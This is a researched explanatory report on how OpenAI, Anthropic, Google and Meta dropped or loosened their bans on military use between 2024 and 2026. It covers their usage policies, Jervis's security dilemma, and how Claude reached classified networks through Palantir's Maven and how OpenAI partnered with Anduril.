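# Frontier AI companies' defense and national security work since 2024

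## Commercial AI and the military before 2024

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. In 2023 the best known were OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google, and Meta (owner of Facebook). At the end of that year, OpenAI and Meta did not allow any military use of their models, while Anthropic and Google had narrower restrictions concerning weapons. By late 2026, several leading developers were supplying models for classified networks at the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025).

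Foreign governments have reason to follow this change. A state that fears the American military has to decide whether an American AI company is just a business or part of the forces it might one day face. It bases that decision on what it can see from outside, and in 2023 the companies and the military were already more involved with each other than the published rules suggested.

### General-purpose models and dual use

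A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but has not been one for a long time. The frontier models of 2023 were large language models. Developers train such a model on huge quantities of books, articles and web pages until it can respond plausibly to almost any text a user types in. They don't program it separately for each kind of work. A manager can paste in a supply contract and ask for a one-page summary, and an intelligence analyst can do the same with a stack of field reports. The model runs the same computation on the same parameters (the numbers fixed by training) for both of them.

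It is hard to permit one use of a foundation model while preventing another. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a Stanford study of 30 developers' rules, Klyman (2024) pointed out that these models can in principle generate any type of content, which makes it difficult to block a particular objectionable use.

Much dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, needs some conversion before an army can use it. Language models need very little because so much of the work of armies and spy agencies is reading and writing. Officials quickly noticed the models' potential. In March 2023, Phillip Chudoba of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets maps and satellite images for the US military and spy agencies, told a conference that "we're all looking at ChatGPT", according to The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023). Steven Aftergood,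 a scholar of government secrecy, told The Intercept that the agency takes in more data every day than its human analysts could ever review.

Some people also had doubts, mostly technical. Language models of that period often made up facts, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of military technology, asked how a model trained on data ending in 2021 would handle a battlefield that changes by the hour. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, said in November 2023 that most of the AI systems then on offer were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles.

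### The security dilemma and distinguishability

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), gives the standard account of how states interpret one another's military preparations. It defines the security dilemma as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. States seldom have a purely defensive option like putting bars on a house's windows. Britain, for example, once needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, whatever the British intended. Other states arm in response, the first state feels less safe than before, and two governments that only wanted to keep what they had can end up in an arms race.

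Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell the weapons and policies that protect a state from those that let it attack. He gave great weight to this second variable, distinguishability, and argued that the dilemma nearly disappears where states can make the distinction. Peaceful states can then recognise each other, get early warning when a neighbour starts buying the means of attack, and agree to ban those means.

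Fortifications are the plainest example of weapons that can be told apart. A fort cannot move. A state that owns a line of forts, some fixed guns and a small army to man them is in no position to occupy anyone else's territory, and its neighbours can see as much. (They may still worry. Hitler built forts as well, and Jervis quotes the German foreign minister explaining in 1936 that a fortified western border would give Germany a freer hand in central Europe.)

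Railways are the opposite case, since the same track can carry grain and troops. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about a possible line to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It argued that building the line would give Britain a defensive advantage, while a Russian line to the same place would give Russia an offensive one. The memorandum recommended building and did not mention the possibility that neither country would. Jervis adds that transport links alarm other states more when they have "no commercial value", because only a military motive is left. It follows that a line with plenty of commercial value gives a worried neighbour almost no evidence of the builder's intentions, and the same applies to a general-purpose language model.

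Jervis applied distinguishability to attack and defence. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have since applied it to military and civilian use, the related question that commercial AI raises. From here on, "distinguishability" means how easily an outside state can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use.

Some diplomats thought it hopeless to try to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, held that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, then British foreign secretary, replied that practical people can still recognise cases on either side of a blurred line. Jervis largely agreed with Simon. He granted that navies and tactical aircraft are hard to classify, and that a state that misreads its neighbour makes matters worse, because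 it believes it has been warned of aggression and arms in response.

Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds. In the worst, attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the postures apart; Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this. If defence has the advantage but the postures still look alike, states can often find policies acceptable to all of them, and he judged most of history to be of this sort. If states can tell the postures apart but attack has the advantage, aggression remains possible, but others get some warning. He called the last combination, with visible differences and a strong defence, "doubly stable". Montgomery (2006) later qualified this in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, arguing that a state can safely reveal peaceful motives only where the postures visibly differ and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

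### Four signs of separation

A rival government cannot inspect an AI company's servers, so it has to rely on what it can observe. It could reasonably look for four signs.

A rival trying to judge whether a model is civilian can most easily check whether the company has publicly banned military use of its models. It can also check whether the company that builds the model is separate from the companies that equip the armed forces. If the military buys a visibly different model from the one the public uses, an outsider has some basis for treating the public one as civilian. Another sign is that no soldier, analyst or contractor appears to be using the model for military work.

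These signs are not equally good evidence. Forts reassure because they physically cannot advance, but nothing physical stops a company from departing from what its web page says. Organisation is harder to change overnight, though investment and resale agreements can tie two separate companies closely together. A distinct product is the sign most like a fort. Jervis lists Russia's adoption of a different railway gauge among purely defensive measures. The gauge kept foreign trains out, and anyone could check it by measuring the track. It is less clear what the equivalent would be for two language models that share most of their parameters. The absence of military use would settle the matter if a rival could establish it, but a lack of reports cannot rule out such use, even though a single leaked document can reveal it.

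### Project Maven and Google's 2018 principles

Google developed AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. In April 2018, thousands of its employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* put the number of signatures above 4,000. In response, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and about a week later, on June 7, Pichai published a set of AI principles, according to AFP's *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

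In the principles, issued at the high point of the protest, Google pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose main purpose or implementation is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It promised to keep working with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

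The main-purpose test suits a system built for one job, such as weapon-guidance software. A general-purpose model has no such main purpose, since an officer can use it to draft a strike plan and a student can use the same model to draft an essay. The word "implementation" leaves room to argue that a particular deployment crosses the line, but someone would have to examine that deployment, and a foreign government cannot.

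Project Maven continued after Google left. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024), Palantir, a data-analysis company with a long record of military contracts, took over the work. The protest put some distance between Google and the Pentagon, but the Pentagon did not go without the technology for long, and rival countries had little reason to be less concerned about American capabilities.

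### Cloud contracts and impact levels

Before 2024, large technology companies competed to rent computing power to the national security agencies. In 2019 the Pentagon awarded JEDI, a single large cloud contract, to Microsoft. Amazon and Oracle challenged the award, and the Pentagon later cancelled it, citing delays, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon awards $9bn cloud contract to Google, Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft* (2022). In 2020, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle won a CIA cloud contract that The Intercept described as reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars over its life.

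In December 2022, the Pentagon replaced JEDI with a $9 billion contract shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, for a network that handles unclassified, secret and top-secret data (Copp and O'Brien, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*, 2022). The contract runs through 2028 and covers services "at all classification levels, from headquarters to the tactical edge" (units in the field), in wording relayed in IEEE ComSoc's *AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle win $9B DoD cloud computing contract (JWCC)* (2022). In Amazon's own announcement, *Amazon Web Services selected for U.S. Department of Defense Joint Warfighting Cloud*, Levy called the contract "key to enabling critical warfighter capabilities" and gave as an example the Pentagon's programme for linking command and control across all its forces.

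The Pentagon grades cloud systems by impact level, which sets how sensitive the data on them can be. Levels 4 and 5 are for controlled unclassified information, and level 6 and above are for classified information. Approvals at these levels recur throughout the later history of military AI. An approval shows what kind of data a system may hold, but not whether people use it to process invoices or choose targets.

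The cloud contracts had considerably weakened the second sign of separation, organisation, before any of the companies sold the Pentagon a language model. Google was both a frontier developer and a military cloud supplier. OpenAI was a separate company, but Microsoft, a major defense contractor, had invested $13 billion in it and resold its software. Anthropic and Meta had no share in the 2022 contract and were less closely tied to the military. A foreign analyst in 2023 could not have clearly separated American commercial AI companies from the military by their organisation, though some were plainly closer to it than others.

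### The companies' rules at the end of 2023

A usage policy, also called an "acceptable use policy", is a supplier's written rules on what customers may do with a model. Developers make the rules binding by including them in their terms of service or the model's licence. According to Klyman, the usual penalties are limiting how many queries the offender can send or closing the account. Many developers also train the model to refuse requests that would break the rules.

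OpenAI had the most explicit ban on military use. Until January 10, 2024, it prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. Its 2023 list of prohibited uses also included high-risk government decision-making. Taken literally, the policy ruled out any use by Chudoba's agency.

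Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which governed the language model it released in July 2023, was just as broad. It ruled out use related to "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with anything subject to US arms export regulations. Meta made the policy part of the licence, so violating it was also a breach of contract. But Llama 2 was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines, where Meta could not see how it was used. Klyman considered enforcement a serious weakness of usage policies, especially those of open developers, but thought they could still deter misuse because most companies are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule even if nobody enforces it. That is plausible for a defense contractor with a legal department, but much less so for a foreign army.

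Anthropic did not ban all military use. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from September 15 of that year, prohibited customers from designing, marketing, distributing or using weapons. It also prohibited "battlefield management applications", in a clause on covert tracking and surveillance that also covered facial recognition and predictive policing. The policy was stricter on police than on armed forces. It barred every law enforcement application apart from a short list of exceptions, such as back-office work and the search for missing people, and had no equivalent clause for the military. A military logistics office that used Claude to summarise its maintenance manuals would not obviously have broken any rule.

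Google's case was different again, because its 2018 principles limited what the company itself would design and deploy. Its rules for customers were in the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023), which covers crime, incitement to violence and tracking people without their consent, but has no clause on military use.

Practice varied outside these four. Klyman found explicit prohibitions on weapons-related content at six of the 30 developers, including the French company Mistral. Klyman also noted that a developer may negotiate a private contract with a customer, such as a weapons manufacturer, on looser terms than its public policy. Anyone relying on the public policy would then be misled about what the model is used for. Klyman had regulators and the public in mind, but the same problem applies to foreign ministries.

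### Military use during 2023

At the end of 2023, none of the four companies was selling a separate military edition of its model. This was probably reassuring at the time, because it suggested that they had no military customers. But it also meant that any military use would involve the same models civilians used, so an outsider would have no difference to detect.

The Pentagon reportedly made some use of OpenAI's models through Microsoft. In October 2023, the US Space Force hosted an AI training seminar in Los Angeles. The materials included a Microsoft presentation on how the Pentagon could use OpenAI's tools for tasks from document analysis to machine maintenance, according to *Microsoft pitched OpenAI to the Pentagon as a battlefield tool*, Progressive Hub's reprint of a story by The Intercept. The presentation does not show that the Pentagon used the tools. Stronger evidence appeared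 only in March 2026, when Wired reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented in 2023 with Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year under Microsoft's own terms, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, but would not say exactly when the Pentagon got access. Only the unnamed sources support the claim of testing, but Microsoft's confirmation shows that a government customer could get OpenAI's models through Microsoft despite OpenAI's ban.

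The Intercept looked through customised chatbots that ChatGPT users had built and found signs that American military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

Little of this had appeared in the press by December 2023. Public reporting showed two outright bans on military use and two partial ones, a great deal of interest from military and intelligence officials, and no confirmed military deployment of any frontier model. In May 2023, The Intercept asked OpenAI how it would enforce its ban if an intelligence agency wanted to use ChatGPT. A spokesperson replied with a link to the policy and declined to comment further. OpenAI deleted the words "military and warfare" from the policy in January 2024.

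## How the bans on military use were withdrawn, January 2024 to February 2025

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all loosened their rules within thirteen months. OpenAI deleted a phrase from its list of forbidden uses. Anthropic kept its public rules but wrote exceptions into its contracts with chosen government agencies. Google replaced a list of things it would not build with a general promise to weigh benefits against risks. Meta also changed the terms for its open-weight Llama models in November 2024. The wording that remains in the published rules matters because a published ban is the easiest sign of a company's separation from the military for a foreign government to check.

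### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

On January 10, 2024, OpenAI published a rewritten usage policy on its website that no longer mentioned the military. The company had replaced its explicit ban on military use with a broader rule against users harming themselves or others, with "develop or use weapons" as an example.

OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept reported the same week. The changelog at the foot of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the January 2024 revision only as making the policies clearer and adding "more service-specific guidance", and does not mention that a ban ended.

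OpenAI's explanation changed over the following days. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others". Felix would not say whether that principle covered all military use, but said that nobody, including a military, could use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to do some national security work, and mentioned cybersecurity tools it was planning with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Verdict printed a fuller version of the statement, in which OpenAI said its old rule on "military" use had not made clear whether such projects were allowed.

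At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 16, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, described the old rule as "essentially a blanket" prohibition, according to Tangermann in Futurism. By then the company was working with the Pentagon on open-source cybersecurity software, as NBC San Diego also reported, and looking into ways to prevent suicide among veterans.

The new text allowed much more than these two projects, which few people would object to. A military supply office could now use ChatGPT to process purchase orders, and a headquarters could use it to write software, both of which the old rule had prohibited. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of military technology, told The Intercept that the narrower wording left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it stayed out of weapons development in the strict sense. She thought it would be disingenuous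 to contribute to warfighting systems while claiming no involvement in weapons, because a weapon depends on the command and control around it.

An outside reader could infer from the new text that OpenAI accepted military customers but refused weapons work. Much of what a military does is hard to classify this way. For example, an analyst might ask a model to summarise reports on a building that the air force may later bomb. The analyst is not obviously using a weapon, and neither the policy nor Felix's answers made clear whether OpenAI would object.

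### Anthropic's exceptions for chosen agencies

Anthropic's public rules already allowed some military work, so it had less to withdraw. In June 2024 it announced that its models were available in the online marketplace Amazon runs for American intelligence agencies, and that it had written exceptions to its usage policy for selected government customers. According to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, the exceptions permitted legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence for purposes such as combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The rules against disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons still applied to these customers. Anthropic limited the exceptions to models at level 2 on its own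 scale of potential danger.

This was the most open of the three changes. Anthropic announced it and explained what the exceptions did and did not allow, but did not name the agencies or publish the contracts. Its example of early warning is also less reassuring to other countries than it sounds. Jervis counted early warning among the things that ease the security dilemma, but an agency that uses Claude to spot a neighbour's troops massing at a border also learns where they are.

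In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025), relying on one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic was planning four more exceptions. Government customers would be able to use Claude in cyber operations with a human involved. Until then, they had used it only for tasks like analysing cyber threats. Claude would also be able to make recommendations about foreign intelligence as well as analyse it. Customers could have it write war-game scenarios and military training materials, and could try out possible future uses in test environments, which Anthropic had previously restricted.

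Anthropic sued the Pentagon in 2026. The Pentagon had used Claude through other companies' platforms, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the usage policy those companies accepted. By January 2026 that policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, certain intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had said publicly in 2024 that it would keep its rule against "malicious cyber operations". It could argue that a lawful attack by the US government is not malicious. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare remained throughout, and the 2026 dispute was about those.

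The order also describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model. A foreign government that obtained the contract would therefore learn what the Pentagon had agreed to, but not how it actually used the model.

By spring 2026, Anthropic's public policy at least disclosed that the company may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, points out that the public cannot find out which exceptions Anthropic has granted. The public policy still includes the ban on weapons, but readers can no longer assume that the ban applies to the US government.

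### The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

While the companies were relaxing their rules, the US government was telling its agencies to use more of the companies' technology. On October 24, 2024, President Joe Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security. It runs to nearly 40 pages, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS.

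Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that recent advances in AI happened mostly outside government, with the computing power and expertise behind large language models concentrated in private companies. It warns that the government risks losing ground to "strategic competitors" if it does not move quickly, in partnership with industry, to use these models. The memorandum therefore sets the objective of using powerful AI, including general-purpose models, for national security, with safeguards for human rights and civil liberties.

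The memorandum required the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned new computing facilities, and to build ones that could run frontier AI for intelligence analysis where appropriate. It also made the government responsible for protecting AI companies from foreign spies. Officials had 90 days to review whether intelligence priorities adequately covered threats to the American AI industry, and 180 days to identify the points in the AI supply chain that a foreign power could most plausibly disrupt.

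According to the memorandum, many functions performed by separate, purpose-built tools might in future be better served by systems relying on "a shared, multi-purpose AI capability". A foreign analyst can infer something about how a purpose-built tool is used from its design, but most of those clues would disappear if the agencies replaced a hundred such tools with one general model. The memorandum also has a classified annex, partly about countering adversaries' use of AI, so rivals know that there is a part of the policy they cannot read.

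OpenAI (2024) welcomed the memorandum the same day in a statement on national security. It suggested that it could now support more work for the US and its allies, including logistics, translation, summarising documents and studying how to reduce civilian harm. It listed its existing government work as the DARPA project, paperwork at the US Agency for International Development and bioscience research with Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI kept its rule against developing weapons, and said its product policy and national security teams would review each proposed use. Logistics was nonetheless much closer to combat than the suicide prevention work of January, because moving fuel and ammunition is a large part of fighting a war.

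### Google's rewritten principles

In May 2024, Google's *AI Principles*, which date from 2018, still listed four kinds of application that the company would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Google added at the end that the list "may evolve".

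On February 4, 2025, Google removed the whole list. The new version of Google's *AI Principles* has three headings, on innovation, responsible development and collaboration, and names no application that Google refuses to build. Instead, Google commits to developing and deploying AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". It also commits to human oversight, due diligence and feedback to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

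Under the old text, Google already weighed benefits against risks for technologies likely to cause overall harm, and might still build them if the benefits were large enough. Weapons were listed separately, as something Google would not build whatever the benefits. The 2025 revision removed the outright refusals and left only the weighing of benefits against risks. A government would judge that almost any weapon it wants passes such a test. An air-defence missile, for example, protects the people below, and international law lets states have missiles. The new text does not show that Google intended to build weapons, but an outsider cannot use it to identify any weapon that Google would refuse to build.

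Under its old principles, Google was already supposed to consider whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or building custom ones. *Responsible AI*, Google's post announcing the change, keeps this distinction, saying the company would take into account whether a project needed specially made technology or used what was already widely available. This makes sense as a measure of Google's own responsibility, since it is less involved when it sells an army the same product it sells to everyone. But a foreign government might well prefer that the army buy a custom system, which it would have some chance of recognising as military.

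Google announced the update to its principles in a post that did not mention the pledges it had removed. When AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred the news agency back to the post, according to Fortune (2025). US senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch objected in a letter to Sundar Pichai that the new wording gave no guidance on what Google would or would not develop, and asked whether the company was working on anything that could be considered a weapon (Senator Markey's office, 2025).

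The revised principles seem to have stayed in place since. ConductAtlas' *Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks* shows the sentence about benefits and risks unchanged on September 24, 2026.

### The case for changing the rules, and the objections

By early 2025 the companies had settled on a common justification. In a statement in October 2024, OpenAI said that democracies should keep leading in AI development, guided by freedom, fairness and respect for human rights. Google used nearly the same sentence in a post a little over three months later, with "equality" in place of "fairness", and cited a global competition for AI leadership. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), made the case more strongly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writing of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic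 adversaries. He gave this as the reason Anthropic had sought out military and intelligence work.

OpenAI cited clarity and cybersecurity, rather than this reason, when it deleted its ban in January 2024. Google gave other reasons too, saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology as pervasive as the mobile phone and that bodies such as the G7 had published common standards that companies could follow.

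The argument that democracies should lead in AI is serious, because if authoritarian governments will use AI in their armed forces whatever American companies do, a refusal by those companies weakens only democracies. This is a reason to supply democratic governments, but it does not determine which uses a company should allow. In October 2024, OpenAI held both that democracies should lead and that nobody should use its models to develop weapons. Google could have sold the Pentagon translation and logistics software while still refusing to build weapons.

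When OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril in December 2024 to defend against drones, some employees doubted that the company could confine its technology to that purpose. They asked what would stop it from being used against aircraft with people on board. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with an arms manufacturer, while others supported the deal. Executives replied that the work was purely defensive, that elected governments needed the best technology, and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Some employees answered that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. This account comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which draws on internal messages seen by the Washington Post.

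The reply about allies points to a real gap, because a model supplied to the American military can end up helping a partner that is not a democracy. Another problem is that an official in Beijing could apply the executives' reasoning about authoritarian states to the United States, and would have better evidence for it after each of these policy changes. Two sides that reason this way are in a security dilemma, though the executives may still have been right about their rivals' plans.

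Outside critics mostly focused on the wording. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, thought OpenAI had moved from a standard of safety to one of legality. Khlaaf told The Intercept that developing weapons and waging war are often lawful, so a rule based on legality excludes little. In a 2022 paper, Khlaaf and OpenAI researchers had warned of the risk of military use. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the new policy was vague about enforcement. She also found the timing of the wording change notable, given the use of AI to target civilians in Gaza.

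Google's change drew similar criticism. The Electronic Privacy Information Center objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that vague language had replaced firm commitments and would let the company pursue military weapons and surveillance. Amnesty International (2025) called the decision a dangerous precedent and warned that Google could now sell technology for mass surveillance and semi-automated drone strikes. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who had spent five years putting the original principles into practice at Google Cloud, wrote that "the last bastion is gone," VentureBeat reported.

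Khlaaf's other objection was that language models were too error-prone and biased for use in war, and would produce imprecise operations that killed more civilians. This is now a weaker argument against all military use. Axios reported that better reliability was one reason Anthropic considered wider permissions in 2025. The argument remains stronger against weapons that select and attack targets on their own, because Anthropic still considered Claude too unreliable for them in early 2026.

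### OpenAI's rules in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has revised its policy several times since. In October 2025 it put national security back on its list of prohibited uses, barring "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". This made its policy similar to Anthropic's, which sets a public rule and privately grants some customers exceptions. A reader could now assume that any agency openly using ChatGPT for intelligence work had OpenAI's approval, but could not find out what OpenAI had approved.

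OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (July 2026) sets out the principles the company uses to decide on such partnerships, including its existing Pentagon work. OpenAI says it consulted staff and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process. The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or public oversight. They do not rule out offensive military operations. OpenAI rejects a fixed line between offence and defence, arguing that the same capability can count as either depending on its purpose and context.

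The principles permit help with targeting, subject to closer scrutiny. They do not require a person to approve every action by a system, provided that people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other limits on its operation. The employees who doubted in 2024 that OpenAI would keep to defensive work were right about the company's direction.

The policy on OpenAI's website, in force since November 20, 2026, still prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use", and now names conventional weapons. It also allows OpenAI to grant chosen partners case-by-case exceptions to "certain restrictions", without specifying which ones. Military use of the models for targeting would seem to require an exception to the weapons rule. OpenAI expects its decisions on individual cases to form a body of precedent that makes the principles clearer over time, and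 has promised to share those precedents within the company.

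## Partnerships with defense contractors, 2024 and 2025

The new rules let developers take on military customers, but classified files have to stay on approved networks. Getting software onto those networks takes accreditation and a lot of work to connect it to existing systems. Palantir and Amazon had done this for years, so Anthropic reached classified users through them. Other developers also made deals with contractors.

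The developers and the contractors remained separate companies, but their products began to run as parts of one system. Corporate structure therefore became an even less reliable sign of how separate their work was.

### How Claude reached classified networks

In November 2024, Palantir announced that it and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would offer Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models to American intelligence and defense agencies.

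Palantir hosted Claude in an AWS-supported environment accredited at impact level 6 and used Amazon SageMaker, a service for running AI models. According to Scientific American, this allowed Claude to work with information classified up to "secret".

Analysts do not visit Anthropic's website to use the model. They work in Palantir's own software, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which sends their requests to Claude and receives the replies. Palantir's commercial customers can choose from a catalogue of language models, but classified networks offered far fewer, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

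The model also needs military data that was not in its training data. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose an analyst who covers Iraq asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The software searches a library of documents that this analyst is cleared to read, finds recent reports on naval deployments, and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes an answer based on the reports. If the same analyst asks about spies in China, the model gets no documents, because the library has none on that subject. Secure systems often erase the questions and answers at the end of a session.

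The analyst may read the model's answer directly, or the contractor's software may pass it to another program. The model helps to write a report if that program is a word processor, or contributes to a strike if it is a system for planning air strikes. The contractor and the military decide which programs to connect, and they can change the connections without altering the model.

Most of this process is the same in civilian business. In its announcement, Palantir described an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents, built with AIP and Claude, to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. Palantir said it was now giving the government and its allies the same advantage. A foreign analyst who obtained a copy of the software would find much of the same technology the insurer uses. The clearest evidence of military use would be in the data and connections, which are on a classified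 network.

### What Maven Smart System does

The best documented military use of Claude through Palantir is in Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and supporting targeting. The software grew out of Project Maven, the programme Google left in 2018. By March 2026 every American regional command was using Maven Smart System, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

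The software speeds up a process that otherwise involves many people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the usual steps. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff list possible targets and places not to strike, such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to the targets, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners then turn the list into a war plan, which operations staff use to write orders for individual units.

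Maven puts much of this work on one map. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including drone video and satellite images. Computer-vision models, which are trained to recognise objects in pictures, mark possible targets with a yellow box. A user can select a target and compare available aircraft or other weapons nearby by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

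In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Most of that gain probably had little to do with Claude, which reached classified networks only in November 2024.

Language models were added through AIP. One of its tools answers questions about documents users upload, and another provides assistants that can use an organisation's own information. A third lets staff build language-model functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said language models could also find patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, and develop possible courses of action.

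Accounts differ on how much the language model matters to the system. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on, because the parts that combine data and assess damage are older than large language models. It says Claude helps coordinate the other components and makes them easier to operate, but does not directly recommend targets. An unnamed official at the geospatial agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

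Both accounts could be right, since a better interface can save a lot of time without choosing anything. But Batir describes more than an interface. An assistant that suggests what the enemy intends and how to respond affects which targets a commander considers, even if a person makes the final selection, as Pentagon policy requires.

Palantir can also automate its platform enough that a person approves a target and the software links the sensor to the weapon, according to Rozouvan in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and sent it on from a phone or tablet.

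### Who held the contract, and what Anthropic could see

Palantir held the main contract for Maven, and the contract's ceiling passed $1 billion in May 2025. Anthropic signed its first direct agreement with the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, only in 2025, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Before then, a search of Pentagon contracts for AI developers' names would have missed Claude.

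Anthropic could see very little of how its models were used on classified systems. In April 2026, it told an appeals court that it had no visibility into a deployed model and no technical way to shut it down, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In an earlier declaration, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who leads Anthropic's government work, said that Claude ran in a contractor-managed system cut off from outside networks and that Anthropic could not push updates into it, AIChief reported.

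Anthropic had an interest in saying that it could not see activity on classified networks, because the Pentagon was arguing that the company might interfere with military operations. But the California court's order supports Anthropic on this point, and a classified network would hardly be secure if an outside company could watch it. A developer that cannot see how its models are used has to rely on what its customers choose to tell it.

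The November 2024 announcement listed fairly mild uses, such as reviewing documents, finding patterns in data and helping officials make decisions when time is short. By February 2026, Anthropic said the Pentagon and other agencies also used Claude for operational planning and cyber operations. Press reports that year connected Claude to American operations in Venezuela and Iran.

The Pentagon has since removed Claude from Maven. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, spoke of Maven users working with models from OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Integrating a new model took real work, but Maven continued. It is more useful for a rival to know that Maven can run on several commercial models than to know which company supplies the model this month.

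### OpenAI and Anduril

Anduril makes drones, sensor towers and Lattice, a program that combines data from many sensors into one picture. On December 4, 2024, the company announced a partnership with OpenAI to improve defenses against drones. The announcement, reprinted in Soldier Systems Daily as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance U.S. Artificial Intelligence Leadership*, says the companies would "explore" how advanced models could quickly combine time-sensitive data and reduce the burden on operators. They planned to train the models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and operations.

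The partnership was less strictly limited to countering drones than it first appeared. The announcement described threats from "legacy manned platforms" as well as drones, and promised to improve defenses against drones "and other aerial devices". Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) called anti-drone systems the partnership's "initial focus". So the OpenAI employees who doubted the limit would hold had good reason. The Decoder noted that Anduril was also developing autonomous drones capable of lethal attacks.

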